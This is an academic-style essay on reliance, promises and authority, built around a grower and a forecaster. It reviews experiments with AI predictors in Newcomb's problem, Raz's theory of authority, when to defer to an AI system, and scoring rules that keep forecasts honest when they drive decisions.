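The grower might pay the forecaster £40 more for her seed because she feels that he knows what she will do, or that he is counting on her, even if she has taken no side in decision theory. Psychologists and economists have studied both feelings, mostly by giving people small sums of money and watching what they do.

### Newcomb's problem for a few dollars

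In the preprint *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) report four online studies with 1,305 participants. Their basic game is Newcomb's problem with an AI system as the predictor, $1 in box A, and either $3 or nothing in box B. The experimenters told participants that the AI had already made its prediction and that nothing they did could change what was in box B. They didn't say how accurate the AI was. The AI made no real predictions; in the first study, for example, they programmed it to "predict" that everybody would take one box.

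That study had 200 participants. Half saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and 41 per cent of that half took only box B. The other half saw a picker wheel that supposedly decided at random whether to fill the box, and 26 per cent of them took only box B. The second study had 601 participants. When the experimenters only mentioned an AI system, 45 per cent took only box B. Another group first talked to a chatbot that asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to risk. It had instructions to end by claiming to know what they would do next. In this group, 42 per cent took only box B, so the chat made no real difference. When a random generator replaced the AI, 15.3 per cent took only box B, whether or not people had tried the generator beforehand. Across both studies, the odds of taking only box B were 3.39 times as high with the AI as without it (95 per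 cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

Nobody has a good reason to leave the dollar behind when a wheel determines what is in the box, so the people who did so had presumably misunderstood the game or felt like gambling. Some of those who faced the AI must have left the dollar for the same reasons. The effect of the supposed prediction is therefore the difference between the groups in the share who left it, which was 15 percentage points in the first study and nearly 30 in the second.

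Naito and Shirado calculate that taking one box reduced earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. About 43 per cent of those who faced the AI gave up the guaranteed dollar, an average loss of 43 cents per person. The most they could have earned was $4 if box B was always full and $1 if it was always empty, which gives the two ends of the range. Both figures assume that people's choices were unrelated to the contents of the box, as was true in this game. If the predictor had been right nine times in ten, people who took one box would have averaged $2.70 and people who took both $1.30.

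In the third study, 303 people read three stories and said what they would do. In one, a job applicant has finished her interviews with a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already made its decision when an equally attractive company invites her to interview. The other stories concerned a free data coupon and a low-paid freelance task. When the story mentioned no prediction, people turned down the extra opportunity in 10.6 per cent of cases. They did so in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction and in 36.6 per cent when human experts had, so the effect isn't limited to AI predictions.

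The stories may have been harder to follow than the boxes. One participant declined the second interview to avoid jeopardising the first company's offer, although the story made clear that nothing could affect the offer any more. This participant seems to have misunderstood the story, so the answer probably doesn't reflect a view about prediction.

### Predictive binding

The AI's forecast and the participant's choice can combine in four ways. If the participant assumes that the forecast will match whatever she does, only two are left. She can take box B and get $3 or take both boxes and get $1, which is an easy choice. Naito and Shirado call it predictive binding when people tie the actions they expect of themselves to what they think the system has predicted, and so consider fewer possible futures.

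This kind of binding is closer to what the participant sees as a rational requirement than to an obligation, since she has made no agreement with anyone and the AI loses nothing if she takes both boxes. In the second study, the experimenters asked participants how accurate they thought the predictor was and which choice was more rational, but not whether they owed anybody anything. When asked how the AI had affected their decision, people who took only box B often talked about what it might have predicted, while people who took both boxes more often said that they had chosen independently of it. One person who took only box B wrote that they would normally have taken the safe option, but that committing to box B would get them the most money if the AI was highly accurate.

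Naito and Shirado think that the AI led people to reason as evidential decision theorists do, treating their own choice as evidence about what was in the box. They don't regard this as irrational in itself. But it does not fit all of their results. In their model, someone who reasons this way should take only box B if she thinks the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. (The threshold is the sum of the two prizes divided by twice the larger one, or 4/6.) On average, participants in the second study thought the AI would be right about 62 per cent of the time. At that accuracy the expected winnings are:

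- box B alone: 0.62 × $3 = $1.86
- both boxes: $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

So an evidential reasoner with the average belief should have taken both boxes. Some people will have rated the AI well above the average, but those who took one box did not rate it significantly higher than those who took both did.

Naito and Shirado explain this by adding another factor, internal coherence, which is the extent to which a person expects to do what she anticipates doing. Someone with little of it can believe that the AI has foreseen her plan and still think that she is free to depart from it at the last moment. A model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning in this way fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential one, and much better than a purely causal one. But the evidence that the AI increased internal coherence was weak. Under the model, the probability of an increase was 82.6 per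 cent, which Naito and Shirado accept is not decisive.

Some participants' comments suggest another kind of reasoning. A few people who took only box B said they had expected the AI to predict that they would play safe, so they did the opposite. If they were right about the AI, the box was empty and they got nothing. They were trying to outwit the prediction, so it would be odd to describe them as bound by it.

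The effect on choices seems solid, at least in this game, but its explanation is tentative. Ignorance about AI probably doesn't explain it, because people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were more likely to take only box B. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to take only box B. Beliefs about free will made no detectable difference.

### Counting on someone who has promised nothing

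The grower might also feel bound because the forecaster is counting on her. Suppose she never promised to buy seed from him, but he has told her he is ordering some for her, and they both know she read his message. In *Perceiving commitments*, Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2021) studied how people judge someone in roughly that position.

In their first study, 364 people read about two friends, Ashley and Beth, planning a trip to the seaside. Ashley insists that she will pick Beth up at seven, and Beth insists that she will be waiting at nine. Later that evening, Beth changes her mind and messages Ashley that she will be ready at seven. In the morning, Ashley turns off her alarm and arrives at nine. The story had three versions. In one, Ashley never received the message. In another, Beth could see that Ashley had read it, but Ashley didn't answer. In the third, Ashley replied that she would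 come at seven.

Participants said how wrongly Ashley had behaved, how annoyed they would be in Beth's place, and whether they would want to go on another trip with her. They judged Ashley much more harshly if she had read the message than if she had not received it. Whether she had replied made no significant difference. Measured by eta squared, the version people read accounted for roughly 29 per cent of the variation in how wrong they thought her behaviour was, 26 per cent in how annoyed they would be, and 11 per cent in their willingness to travel with her again.

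In the second study, with 123 participants, Betty emails her colleague Ann asking her to bring old data to a workshop. Betty gets an automatic receipt showing that Ann has read the email, but Ann doesn't bring the data. The effect sizes were 0.21 for wrongness, 0.06 for annoyance and 0.17 for willingness to work with Ann again. The third study, about an office party, was inconclusive. It had only 81 participants, and nearly a third of the people who read the story had misunderstood what one of the characters knew. Bonalumi and colleagues therefore ran a fourth study, in which 238 people saw a photo story where the characters made eye contact instead of using a device. The effect on judgments of wrongness was smaller, at 0.14, but the pattern was the same.

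People blame Ashley less when she never got the message, since she then has an excuse. Answering the message rather than just reading it made no significant difference in any of the four studies, although this doesn't prove that it makes no difference at all. Many philosophers would expect a large difference, because only someone who answers has promised anything. The second study is better evidence than Ashley's case. Ashley had already said that she would come at seven, so some readers may have thought that Beth was accepting an offer, whereas Ann, in the second study, had made no such offer.

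Neither woman warned the other, so we can't tell whether readers thought Ann had to bring the data or only that she should have written back to say she wouldn't. Critics of Scanlon's assurance theory can accept the second view, since they allow that Gazza may owe the barman a warning. The grower could probably satisfy the participants in these studies by telling the forecaster in good time not to order the seed.

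### Why people keep promises

People often keep promises even when they could profit by breaking them and nobody would find out. Economists have two main explanations. The expectation explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing someone, and a promise matters because it raises the other person's expectations. The commitment explanation is that people want to keep their word, whatever the other person expects. Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether promissory obligation is based on expectations, but the economists are explaining what motivates people rather than what they owe.

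Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed the expectation explanation in 2006 and tested it with a trust game. In the version that later experimenters adopted, the first player can stay out, in which case both players get 5. If she goes in, the second player chooses between two options:

- **Don't Roll:** he gets 14 and she gets nothing.
- **Roll:** he gets 10, and a die gives her 12 with a probability of five in six, and otherwise nothing.

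In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, the first player relies on the second if she goes in. Before she decides, he can send her a message, and many second players used theirs to promise to roll. Second players rolled more often when they could send messages, and those who thought their partners expected this were more likely to roll.

The promise and the expectation went together, since a man who rolls because he likes to keep his word will probably also think that his partner expects him to roll. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, separated the two. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, and then a computer chose one member of each pair to decide whether to roll. It gave half of these deciders a new partner from another pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partner didn't know. So a decider might face a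 stranger who was hoping for a roll because somebody else had promised her one.

Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own promises. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54 per cent of the time for a stranger whom someone else had promised. They thought both kinds of partner had similar expectations, so a dislike of disappointing expectations wouldn't explain the difference. For strangers who had received no promise, they rolled 52 per cent of the time.

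Thirteen years later, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, got the opposite result. They used Vanberg's switch with 226 students in Rome, but in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where only the second player sends a message. Players who had promised to roll did so 74 per cent of the time for their original partner. They rolled 70 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, which was not significantly less often, and 59 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received no promise. These players seemed to care about what their partner had been led to expect, even when someone else had created the expectation.

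Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments tested different things. Vanberg's students exchanged messages before they knew who would decide, so they could in effect agree that each would roll if chosen. People may want to honour such an agreement whatever the other party expects, while they may keep a one-way promise because of the hopes it raises. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also acknowledge that students in Rome and Thuringia may have different norms about promises.

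Vanberg's test of expectations used deciders who had promised nothing to their current partner. Stone and Stremitzer (2020), in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In*, object that expectations might matter only when they come from one's own promise. They report that Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer found evidence of this in 2017 by varying what people expected from partners who had made them a direct promise. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, later used written scenarios and found a weaker version of the effect. Making a promise left people more sensitive to the other person's expectations. If expectations do depend on promises in this way, the two explanations don't really conflict. But this doesn't explain why the students in Rome did almost as much for strangers who were relying on someone else's promise.

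### The promise that never arrived

Suppose the forecaster writes to the grower promising to ring before a frost, and the letter gets lost in the post. If he knows it never arrived, he knows she isn't counting on him because of it. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, set up a similar situation with 108 pairs of players at Tilburg University. They used the same trust game, and the second player wrote a message by hand. A random draw then decided whether the first player received the message or a blank sheet, and both players knew which it was.

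Second players rolled 59 per cent of the time if their promise had arrived and 39 per cent of the time if it hadn't, which suggests that it matters whether the other player has heard the promise. But among second players whose messages never arrived, 39 per cent of those who had written a promise rolled, compared with 11 per cent of those who had written something else. Ismayilov and Potters first took this as support for the commitment explanation, since an unread promise can't raise the other player's hopes.

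Delivery made players more likely to roll even when the message contained no promise. 45 per cent rolled if it arrived, compared with 11 per cent if it didn't. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that simply passing a sheet of paper from one player to the other makes the two feel closer. The groups were small, and the 11 per cent represents two people out of eighteen, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

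The published version of the paper, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2015), came to a different conclusion. It added a treatment in which players could send messages but not make promises. If promises made people more trustworthy, cooperation should have fallen in this treatment, but it didn't. Apparently, the people who promised to roll were already more likely to do so.

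The figures from Rome partly support this. When players faced a new partner who had received no promise from anyone, 59 per cent of those who had made a promise to their first partner rolled, compared with 39 per cent of those who hadn't. Neither group had promised the new partner anything, so the two groups probably differed in character. Vanberg's experiment showed no such difference (52 and 56 per cent). His main result doesn't depend on whether people who promise differ from those who don't, because he compared only people who had promised and let chance decide whom they faced.

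### Relying more to make a promise stick

In all of these experiments the relying party does little except hope or trust. Stone and Stremitzer gave her a way to put pressure on the other player. They recruited 210 students in California, and 140 of these first had the chance to exchange promises to cooperate. (The other 70 played without promises, as a comparison.) A computer then made one of each pair the decider. The other, the recipient, chose how much to invest, from 0 to 6, before she knew whether the decider would cooperate. He would earn $12 if he did and $15 if he didn't. Her own earnings depended on both choices:

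| Her investment | If he cooperates | If he doesn't | What she loses by his refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 1 | $12.25 | $5.00 | $7.25 |
| 4 | $11.50 | $2.00 | $9.50 |
| 5 | $11.25 | $1.00 | $10.25 |
| 6 | $11.00 | $0.00 | $11.00 |

Investing more than 1 leaves her worse off whether he keeps his promise or breaks it. The only reason to do it is that a broken promise would then hurt her more, and so perhaps hurt him more too. Suppose he feels guilt worth 30 cents for every dollar she would lose. He gains $3 by breaking his promise, so he will keep it only if she stands to lose at least $10. She has to invest 5 to have that much at stake, because 4 falls just short. If she knows this, she does best to invest 5 and earn $11.25.

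Stone and Stremitzer found that people behaved roughly this way when nothing enforced the promises. Deciders were more likely to cooperate the more the recipient had invested. Recipients expected this, and some invested too much. In another treatment, modelled on promissory estoppel, a decider who broke his promise had to compensate the recipient if she had invested anything. Recipients overinvested less in that treatment, as one would expect if they had been overinvesting to influence the decider.

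Stone and Stremitzer call this psychological lock-in. The promisor is locked in by guilt, which is different from the grower's loss of alternatives when she has no other forecaster to turn to. But one can lead to the other. If she makes a show of sending back her frost alarm so that the forecaster will feel he has to ring, she gives up the alarm, though he may well be more likely to ring.

### Do people feel bound to keep relying?

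Most of these experiments were designed to study the party relied on. Bonalumi and colleagues recorded only what readers thought of that party and didn't ask whether Beth or Betty owed anything in return. After the chat, Vanberg's recipients only guessed what the decider would do.

In the trust games, first players choose to rely when they go in. In Ismayilov and Potters's experiment, first players went in 76 per cent of the time after receiving a promise, 55 per cent after some other message and 31 per cent after a blank sheet. In Rome, 76 per cent went in with a promise and 49 per cent without one. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* (Ismayilov and Potters 2017), first players could request a promise. Most of them did, and nearly all the second players then promised. First players trusted these promises more than voluntary ones, although second players were no more likely to keep them.

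These choices, like the investments in Stone and Stremitzer's game, show what makes people willing to rely, but not whether someone who has begun to rely feels she must carry on, because the first player never gets a chance to withdraw.

Naito and Shirado's fourth study comes closer, because its 201 participants played the box game five times with the same supposed AI. After each round, they learned what it had predicted and what they had won. For half of them, it always predicted one box, so box B was full. The proportion who took only box B stayed about the same, although anyone who took both boxes got $4 and saw the AI make a mistake. For the other half, it always predicted both boxes, so box B was empty. Fewer and fewer of these participants took only box B, but 30.6 per cent still did in the last round.

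Naito and Shirado stress that this is twice the 15.3 per cent who took only box B with the random generator, and they say the effect survived five failed predictions in a row. That slightly overstates the result. The prediction that someone would take both boxes failed only when they took one, so a person who took both every time never saw it fail. Even someone who took only box B in every round had seen just four failures before her last choice. The people with the random generator played only once, so we don't know how many of them would have kept taking only box B for five rounds.

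Across both groups, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who keep finding a box empty learn to take the dollar as well. Those who switched had stopped acting as though the AI could foresee their choices, and they could do so without letting anyone down.

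## Does a more accurate predictor have authority over those who rely on it?

The people who played the box game had no good evidence that the AI could foresee their choices, but the grower may have much better evidence about her forecaster. Suppose she has recorded every outlook he has sold her, and her records show that he is right more often than she is. She would be foolish to ignore him. Some people might go further and say that she ought to do what he tells her, as a driver ought to obey a traffic officer. The best-known theory that might support this comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

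### Authority as a service

The central claim of Raz's "service conception" of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is the *normal justification thesis*, which *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) quotes in full. Suppose B already has reasons to act in certain ways. The normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with those reasons by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly. McBride's example is a legislator who decides which side of the road people should drive on. Drivers already have reason to avoid hitting each other, and they will do so better if they all follow the legislator than if each picks a side.

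Raz adds two claims about directives. Under the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Under the *pre-emption thesis*, a directive replaces at least some of those reasons, so people should not weigh the directive alongside the reasons it replaces. Suppose the forecaster has already allowed for an unusually warm sea. If the grower then lowers his forecast because the sea is warm, she counts the same fact twice. She doesn't have to ignore the sea, though. According to *The Service Conception*, Raz has clarified that people may still act on reasons that favour what the directive requires.

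### Ninety right against seventy

Say that every spring the forecaster names the crop that will earn more, barley or beans, and that he is right in 90 per cent of seasons. Judging by herself, the grower is right in 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, a hundred seasons will on average look like this:

| | Forecaster right | Forecaster wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grower right | 63 | 7 |
| Grower wrong | 27 | 3 |

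They disagree in 34 seasons. (With only two crops, they agree when they are both wrong.) If she follows him in all 34, she plants the better crop in 90 of the hundred seasons. If she always overrides him, she uses her own judgement and gets 70. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 80.

When they disagree, she is right in 7 cases out of 34, or about 21 per cent. This assumes that their errors are independent, but dropping that assumption doesn't help her much. If they never made a mistake in the same season, she would be right in 10 disagreements out of 40. If she went wrong every time he did, she would never be right when they disagreed. In every case he is right in 20 more seasons than she is, and that difference must come entirely from seasons in which they disagree.

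She should therefore override him only in cases of a kind she can recognise in advance, where she is right more than half the time. Suppose that 8 of the 34 disagreements follow a winter flood on her low ground, which he can't see from his charts, and that she is right in 5 of them. If she overrides him only after floods, she gains five seasons and loses three, so she gets 92. Feeling sure is a good enough reason to override him only if she has usually been right when she felt sure and he disagreed.

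Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a "track-record" argument, found in Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, for deferring completely to a more reliable authority. It holds that any half-measure, such as balancing your own evidence against the authority's, risks making you less accurate. Weighing the evidence correctly doesn't carry that risk, though tossing a coin does. Suppose he says barley and she would have said beans. If each crop does better equally often, and each of them is equally good at spotting either result, his verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 for barley and hers gives odds of 7 to 3 for beans. The combined odds are 27 to 7 for barley, a probability of about 79 per cent.

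So she should still plant barley, as she would if she had deferred. But if she replaced her judgement with his when they disagree, she would be 90 per cent sure that barley would do better, rather than 79 per cent, and this could cost her money. Suppose a merchant offers her a contract that earns her £100 if barley does better and costs her £600 if beans do. At 90 per cent she would expect to gain £30 by signing, but at 79 per cent she would expect to lose about £44.

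### Giving advice and giving orders

A forecaster can have an excellent record without ever telling anyone what to do. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's theory to governments that use AI and distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A forecast of a dry summer could directly have only theoretical authority. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, favour a very undemanding conception of practical authority as simply authority over action rather than belief, but even this doesn't obviously cover a forecast alone.

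Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, argues that to direct someone is to communicate an intention for her, which she typically adopts without deliberating about it herself. In his example, a colleague phones and tells him to look for a document in the filing cabinet, then on the bookshelf, then in her desk, and he looks where she tells him to. A forecaster who says that barley will do better, by contrast, may have no intention about what the grower plants.

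But suppose he does say, "Plant barley." Stephen Darwall imagines a similar case, in which he would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. The normal justification thesis then seems to give her authority over him. Yet she has no standing to tell him to do something, even if she can tell him that he should do it. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, says that Raz's thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A prize for believing that the summer will be dry would give the grower a reason to want the belief, but no evidence about the summer. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't give her authority.

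The objection matters here because Raz himself connects authority with obligation. He writes that anyone who exercises authority appeals to a duty to obey, and *The Service Conception* cites his view that duties arising from a command are in some sense owed to the person who holds the corresponding right. If the forecaster had this kind of authority, the grower would wrong him by planting beans.

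Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agrees that Darwall's expert has no practical authority, but denies that this refutes his account. McBride reports that Raz thinks the expert has epistemic authority, and that Darwall should believe that, if he is going to invest in a pension fund, he should choose the one she names. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, and the normal justification thesis is no longer satisfied. Raz concludes that an instruction doesn't satisfy the thesis if the only reason to think the instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what is good to do, and the expert didn't base that view on the fact that she would give the instruction.

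The legislator's case is different, because her choice of the left helps to make it the correct side to drive on. The forecaster has no such influence over the summer, so even on Raz's view, the forecaster's accuracy does not give him practical authority over the grower. He might acquire some by assigning each farm in the valley a week to draw water from a small reservoir they share. If the others keep to his schedule, the grower has a reason to use her own week that she didn't have before he wrote it. But this authority wouldn't depend on his accuracy, since he could draw up a good schedule without being able to forecast anything.

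McBride points out that Raz's reply implies that an expert whose advantage disappears as soon as she has spoken won't qualify as an epistemic authority either under the normal justification thesis, unless something is added to the thesis. Raz could perhaps answer that she needed to know better only when Darwall asked her. McBride also notes that Raz treats her advice as conditional, about which fund to choose if Darwall invests. To tell him to invest in that fund, she would need to know a great deal about the rest of his life. Similarly, the forecaster's record concerns which crop earns more, and doesn't show that the grower should plant that crop.

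### Roles and votes

In *The Role of Authority*, Scott Hershovitz (2011) denies that authority has any characteristic job, and adds that being able to do such a job would not be enough to establish authority anyway. A diner may cook better than the chef, for example, but she can't give orders in the kitchen. Hershovitz proposes looking instead at roles such as chef, teacher and parent, and asking whether we can justify the practices they belong to.

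On this view, the forecaster's record can't make up for his lack of a suitable role. If the grower joined a cooperative whose members had agreed to plant whatever the forecaster chose, he might have a claim on her obedience, depending on whether the arrangement was fair and whether she had joined freely. His accuracy might explain why the members chose him, but on its own it would give him no claim on growers outside the cooperative.

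Procedure matters in politics too. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of whether political authorities are legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues similarly that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. Suppose the farmers in the valley vote to open a sluice in March. The forecaster may be right more often than the voters, and may correctly think that they should wait until April, but it would still be wrong for him to secretly close the sluice.

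Raz can accept much of this. He insists that satisfying the normal justification thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority. In his reply to Darwall, he also allowed that his account might leave something out, though he didn't think Darwall's proposed addition would improve it. But if someone who satisfies the thesis may still lack authority, the forecaster can't establish his authority just by citing his 90 per cent record.

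### A policy of deference

The grower's figures give her a good reason to adopt a policy of following the forecaster, except perhaps after floods. If all she wants is the higher-earning crop and she has no better policy, rationality requires her to adopt this one. This requirement is not an obligation to the forecaster, and it lasts only as long as the facts support it.

His record might get worse, for example. If the climate shifts and he is now right in only 60 per cent of seasons, while she is still right in 70 per cent, they will disagree in 46 seasons out of a hundred and she will be right in 28 of them. She should then override him, unless the case is of a kind he is still good at. But she can discover this only if she has kept writing down her own guess before she opens his outlook. (If she lets her own judgement decay, she may lose the ability to override him well.)

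Raz's account faces a related difficulty, because he requires that people be able to know that an authority meets his test. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, interprets this as being able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority meets it, and criticises the requirement. It can be hard to satisfy even in the grower's simple case. A forecaster who, like her, is right 70 per cent of the time would still have about a 15 per cent chance of being right in at least nine seasons out of ten. His chance of being right in at least 27 out of 30 would be less than 1 per cent, but few growers have thirty years' experience of one forecaster.

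The forecaster's or the grower's aims might also change. Peter explains in *Political Authority and Expertise* that, on Raz's conception, a legitimate political authority serves the people subject to it and not its own purposes. If the forecaster starts earning a commission on barley seed, the grower may be able to infer little about his next recommendation from his past record. Whether he still has reason to report honestly depends on how he is paid and how she will use his forecast. Or the grower might decide to grow beans for the sake of the soil. He may still be right about which crop will earn more, but that is no longer what she wants to know.

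Quigley, writing about obedience to the state, questions whether deference should exclude a person's own reasons at all. He thinks an automatic habit of obeying, which people can set aside when necessary, would probably have better results. Since Raz justifies authority by its results, Quigley concludes that Raz's account doesn't give people exclusionary reasons to defer. Such a habit suits the grower well, because she can plant what the forecaster recommends without reconsidering every spring, but stop and think if her field is under water or his outlook is a copy of last year's.

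But she shouldn't stop relying on him too easily. If she overrode him in ten disagreements chosen at random, she would expect to lose about six good seasons. So if she tends to see a special case every year, she might do better with a rule against overriding him.

### The value of deciding for oneself

All this assumes that choosing the better crop is what matters. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, accepts that accuracy isn't always what matters most. His *independence condition*, as McBride quotes it, limits authority to matters where "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". The grower may have good reason to choose her own husband even if an unusually perceptive matchmaker would choose a better one.

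The farmer may still want to learn by making her own mistakes, even though choosing a crop isn't much like choosing a husband. Someone could reasonably accept twenty more bad seasons in a hundred to learn that way. That would be harder to defend if the mistakes harmed other people. A surgeon who ignored a more accurate diagnosis because he wanted to decide for himself would be risking his patient's health.

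The philosopher David Owens raises a further doubt in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* He thinks a narrower problem about authority remains, though he doesn't dispute Raz's answer to why you should let somebody else decide for you. Raz describes his own subject as what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and what standing anyone has to demand it. An accurate forecaster needn't demand this. The grower can follow him for twenty years because he is usually right, and stop the following spring, without ever having been subject to his will.

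### Deferring to an AI system

Lange considers how the track-record argument applies to AI systems that outperform human experts, for instance at reading some medical scans. He thinks some of them qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are in a better position to get the answer right, whether or not they have beliefs. He then asks whether to accept AI Preemptionism, his name for the view that a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons.

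Lange rejects this view, partly because people may assume that a system that is usually right has taken everything into account, including evidence that only they have. He also worries that a doctor who drops her own reading of a scan and accepts the system's verdict loses her reasons without getting others to replace them, since she may not learn which features the system weighed most heavily. He adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that would warn users of mistakes. That is too sweeping, since some systems report probabilities. But a reported probability helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that things given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

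He proposes instead that users treat the output as one reason among others, though normally a very strong one. They should defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
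- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is closer to AI Preemptionism than it sounds, because a user defers unless one of the exceptions applies. Much therefore depends on how she interprets them, especially the last. A doctor nearly always knows something about her patient that the system doesn't. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent, this extra knowledge gives her reason to look again, but she should override the system only if doctors like her have been right more than half the time in disagreements involving that kind of information. A hospital could check this by asking doctors to record their own readings before they see the system's.

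Disagreement between authorities is easier to deal with. Suppose two systems, each right 90 per cent of the time, give opposite answers about whether a patient has a tumour. The two answers cancel out if the systems' errors are independent of each other and of the doctor's, and if all three are as good at spotting tumours as at ruling them out. If half of such patients have tumours, the doctor's own judgement then has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and she should follow it.

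## Must a decision-maker commit to how it will use a forecast?

A forecaster's good record is a reason to defer to him only if he still reports what he believes. His incentive to do so depends on how the grower pays him and how she uses his forecast. Rewarding honesty is fairly easy if he forecasts the weather, but much harder if she chooses what to plant based on his forecast. She may then have to commit to sometimes planting the worse crop.

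### Paying for an honest forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a predictor by comparing the forecast with the outcome. Suppose the grower pays the forecaster a fixed fee to say how likely a dry summer is, then deducts a penalty equal to the gap between his forecast and the outcome, counting a dry summer as 1 and a wet one as 0. If he thinks the chance of a dry summer is 70 per cent and forecasts r, he expects to lose 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which is 0.7 − 0.4r. This loss shrinks as r rises, so he does best to say that a dry summer is certain.

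If she deducts the square of the gap, he does best to tell the truth. Let p be the chance he believes in and r the chance he reports. He expects to lose

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The last term is zero only if r equals p, so any other report costs him more. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. (The theory usually assumes that the predictor cares only about his average payment, not about risk or about what anyone does with the forecast.)

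The other term, p(1 − p), is what an honest forecaster expects to lose because the summer is uncertain. It is largest, at 0.25, when he thinks the chances are even, and shrinks towards zero as he becomes sure either way. He can't reduce it, because he can't make the summer more predictable.

### When the forecast picks the crop

Now suppose she asks him how likely each crop is to succeed in her field. He believes barley has a 50 per cent chance and beans 10 per cent. She plants whichever crop he rates higher and penalises his squared error on that crop alone, since she will never know how the other would have done.

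If he is honest, she plants barley and he expects to lose 0.25. If he says that barley has only a 5 per cent chance, she plants beans, and he expects to lose 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Her chance of a crop falls from 50 per cent to 10, but his record will probably look excellent, because he said that the beans would most likely fail. He prefers beans only because a likely failure is easier to predict than a toss-up.

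A better-designed penalty would not solve the problem. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) reports a 2010 result by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the forecast fixes the action with certainty. A strictly proper rule would make forecasters expect to earn more from an honest report than from any other. Suppose two forecasters agree about barley, but one gives beans a 10 per cent chance of success and the other gives them 20. If a farmer would plant barley on either forecast, barley is the only crop whose outcome can affect the forecasters' pay. Any payment that made the first forecaster strictly prefer to report 10 would make the second prefer it too.

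Chen and Kash extended the analysis to decision rules that involve chance. They showed that a strictly proper scoring rule always exists under full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecast. No such scoring rule exists if the predictor can ever change his forecast for a zero-probability action without changing the probabilities of the other actions. They left open the cases that meet neither condition.

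*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen, is strictly necessary when several experts forecast in a market. With one expert it is almost always necessary, and the exceptions hardly matter. Chen and Kash's earlier paper contains one. Suppose the grower plants each crop with a probability proportional to its forecast, so that barley gets five chances in six and beans one in six. With a suitable scoring rule the forecaster does best to be honest, yet beans have no chance of being planted if he rates them at exactly zero. Even a forecast of 0.1 per cent would give them some chance.

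### Drawing lots

The grower can restore the forecaster's reason to be honest by planting the worse crop occasionally. Suppose she puts nineteen white balls and one black one in a bag. If she draws a white ball, she plants the crop he rates higher, and if she draws the black one, she plants the other. She then divides his penalty by the chance that the planted crop had, 0.95 or 0.05. If she plants the crop he rated lower, his squared error therefore counts twenty times over. An honest forecaster expects to lose

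0.95 × (0.25 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 ÷ 0.05) = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34

The chances cancel out, so his expected loss includes his errors on both crops, as it would if she planted both. If he says 5 per cent for barley, beans become the favourite, but that no longer helps him. He still expects to lose 0.09 on beans and, by the formula above, 0.25 + 0.45² = 0.4525 on barley.

| His report on barley | She always plants the favourite | She draws lots |
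|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (honest) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 5 per cent | 0.09 | 0.5425 |

A formula like this, which takes account of how likely the decision-maker was to choose each action, is a decision scoring rule. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question she never marks, but they have reason to prepare for them all if she might mark any of them and gives more weight to those she was less likely to pick.

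The draw lowers the grower's chance of a successful crop by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.02, from 50 per cent to 48 per cent. This is much better than the 10 per cent chance she has if he lies and she believes him.

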